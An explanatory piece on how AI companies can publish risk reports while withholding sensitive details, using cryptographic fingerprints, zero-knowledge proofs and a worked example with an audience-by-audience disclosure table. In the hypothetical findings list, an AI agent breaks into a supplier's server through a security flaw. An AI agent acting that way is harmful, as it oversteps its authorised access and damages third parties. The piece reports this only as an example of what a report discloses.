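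Even without an enclave, a company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its unredacted report, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a word. If the company released the report two years later, readers could use the fingerprint to check that it was the original. For a short secret such as a chip count, the company would first have to attach a long random number. Otherwise a rival could calculate the fingerprint of every plausible count until one matched.

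A company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a hidden model with a published fingerprint produced a particular result. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo generated such a proof for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. A full evaluation can require many thousands of runs, often on much larger models.

A proof shows that a calculation was correct, but not that the test was good or that the model performed as well as it could. A program also can't easily check a judgement such as METR's about how much of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI. These methods are therefore more promising for test scores and limits on compute than for a whole risk report.

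### One report, four audiences

Suppose the company in the first example has announced its 50,000 chips and its nine-point gain, but not how long it trained the model. It now has to publish a risk report with five findings:

1. The model scored 64 on a test of hacking ability. The company had promised stronger safeguards for any model that scored above 60.
2. Training took 100 days.
3. The company's filter misses 8 per cent of dangerous requests on average across ten categories, but 40 per cent in a category it has just added.
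4. A new way of ordering the training data made training four times as efficient.
5. On 3 March, an AI agent broke into a supplier's server through a flaw that the supplier has since repaired.

The reviewers check these against the public record and find three problems. Anyone who knows the chip count could use the training time to calculate the compute. The last report gave the miss rates for the nine older categories, which add up to 40 and haven't changed, so a reader could multiply the new average by ten and subtract 40 to get the weak category's rate. The supplier announced an outage on 3 March, so the date would reveal the supplier's identity.

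The company replaces the exact training time with a statement that training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It gives the filter's average as "under 10 per cent", so readers can work out only that the new category's rate is below 60 per cent. It plans to publish the exact rate once it has repaired the filter. A named committee approves the remaining redactions and agrees to review them in six months.

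| Finding | Public | Other developers | Outside evaluator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking score | Above the limit by less than 5 points | The same, plus the kinds of attack the model can carry out | All results, and a chance to run its own hidden questions | All results |
| Training time | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same as the public | Exact time and compute | Exact time and compute |
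| Filter | Average under 10 per cent now, exact rates after the repair | The weak category and examples, for safety use only | All results | Rates for every category |
| Training method | Better methods contributed to the gain | Same as the public | The method and its effect | The size of the gain |
| Break-in | What the agent did, without the date or supplier | The same, plus how to prevent it | Full logs | Full report |

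The government doesn't receive the training method because it doesn't need the method to judge how fast the company is advancing, and another copy would give thieves another target. The evaluator sees everything, publishes its own conclusion about the risk, and says publicly whether that conclusion depends on anything the company removed.

A rival can still learn something from the public version. If it assumes that training lasted no more than 200 days, it can calculate that the company used at most four times as much compute as for its previous model. That would explain six of the nine points, so the rival can infer that better methods helped at least as much as doubling the compute would have. But the report gives the rival no reason to look at the order of the training data.
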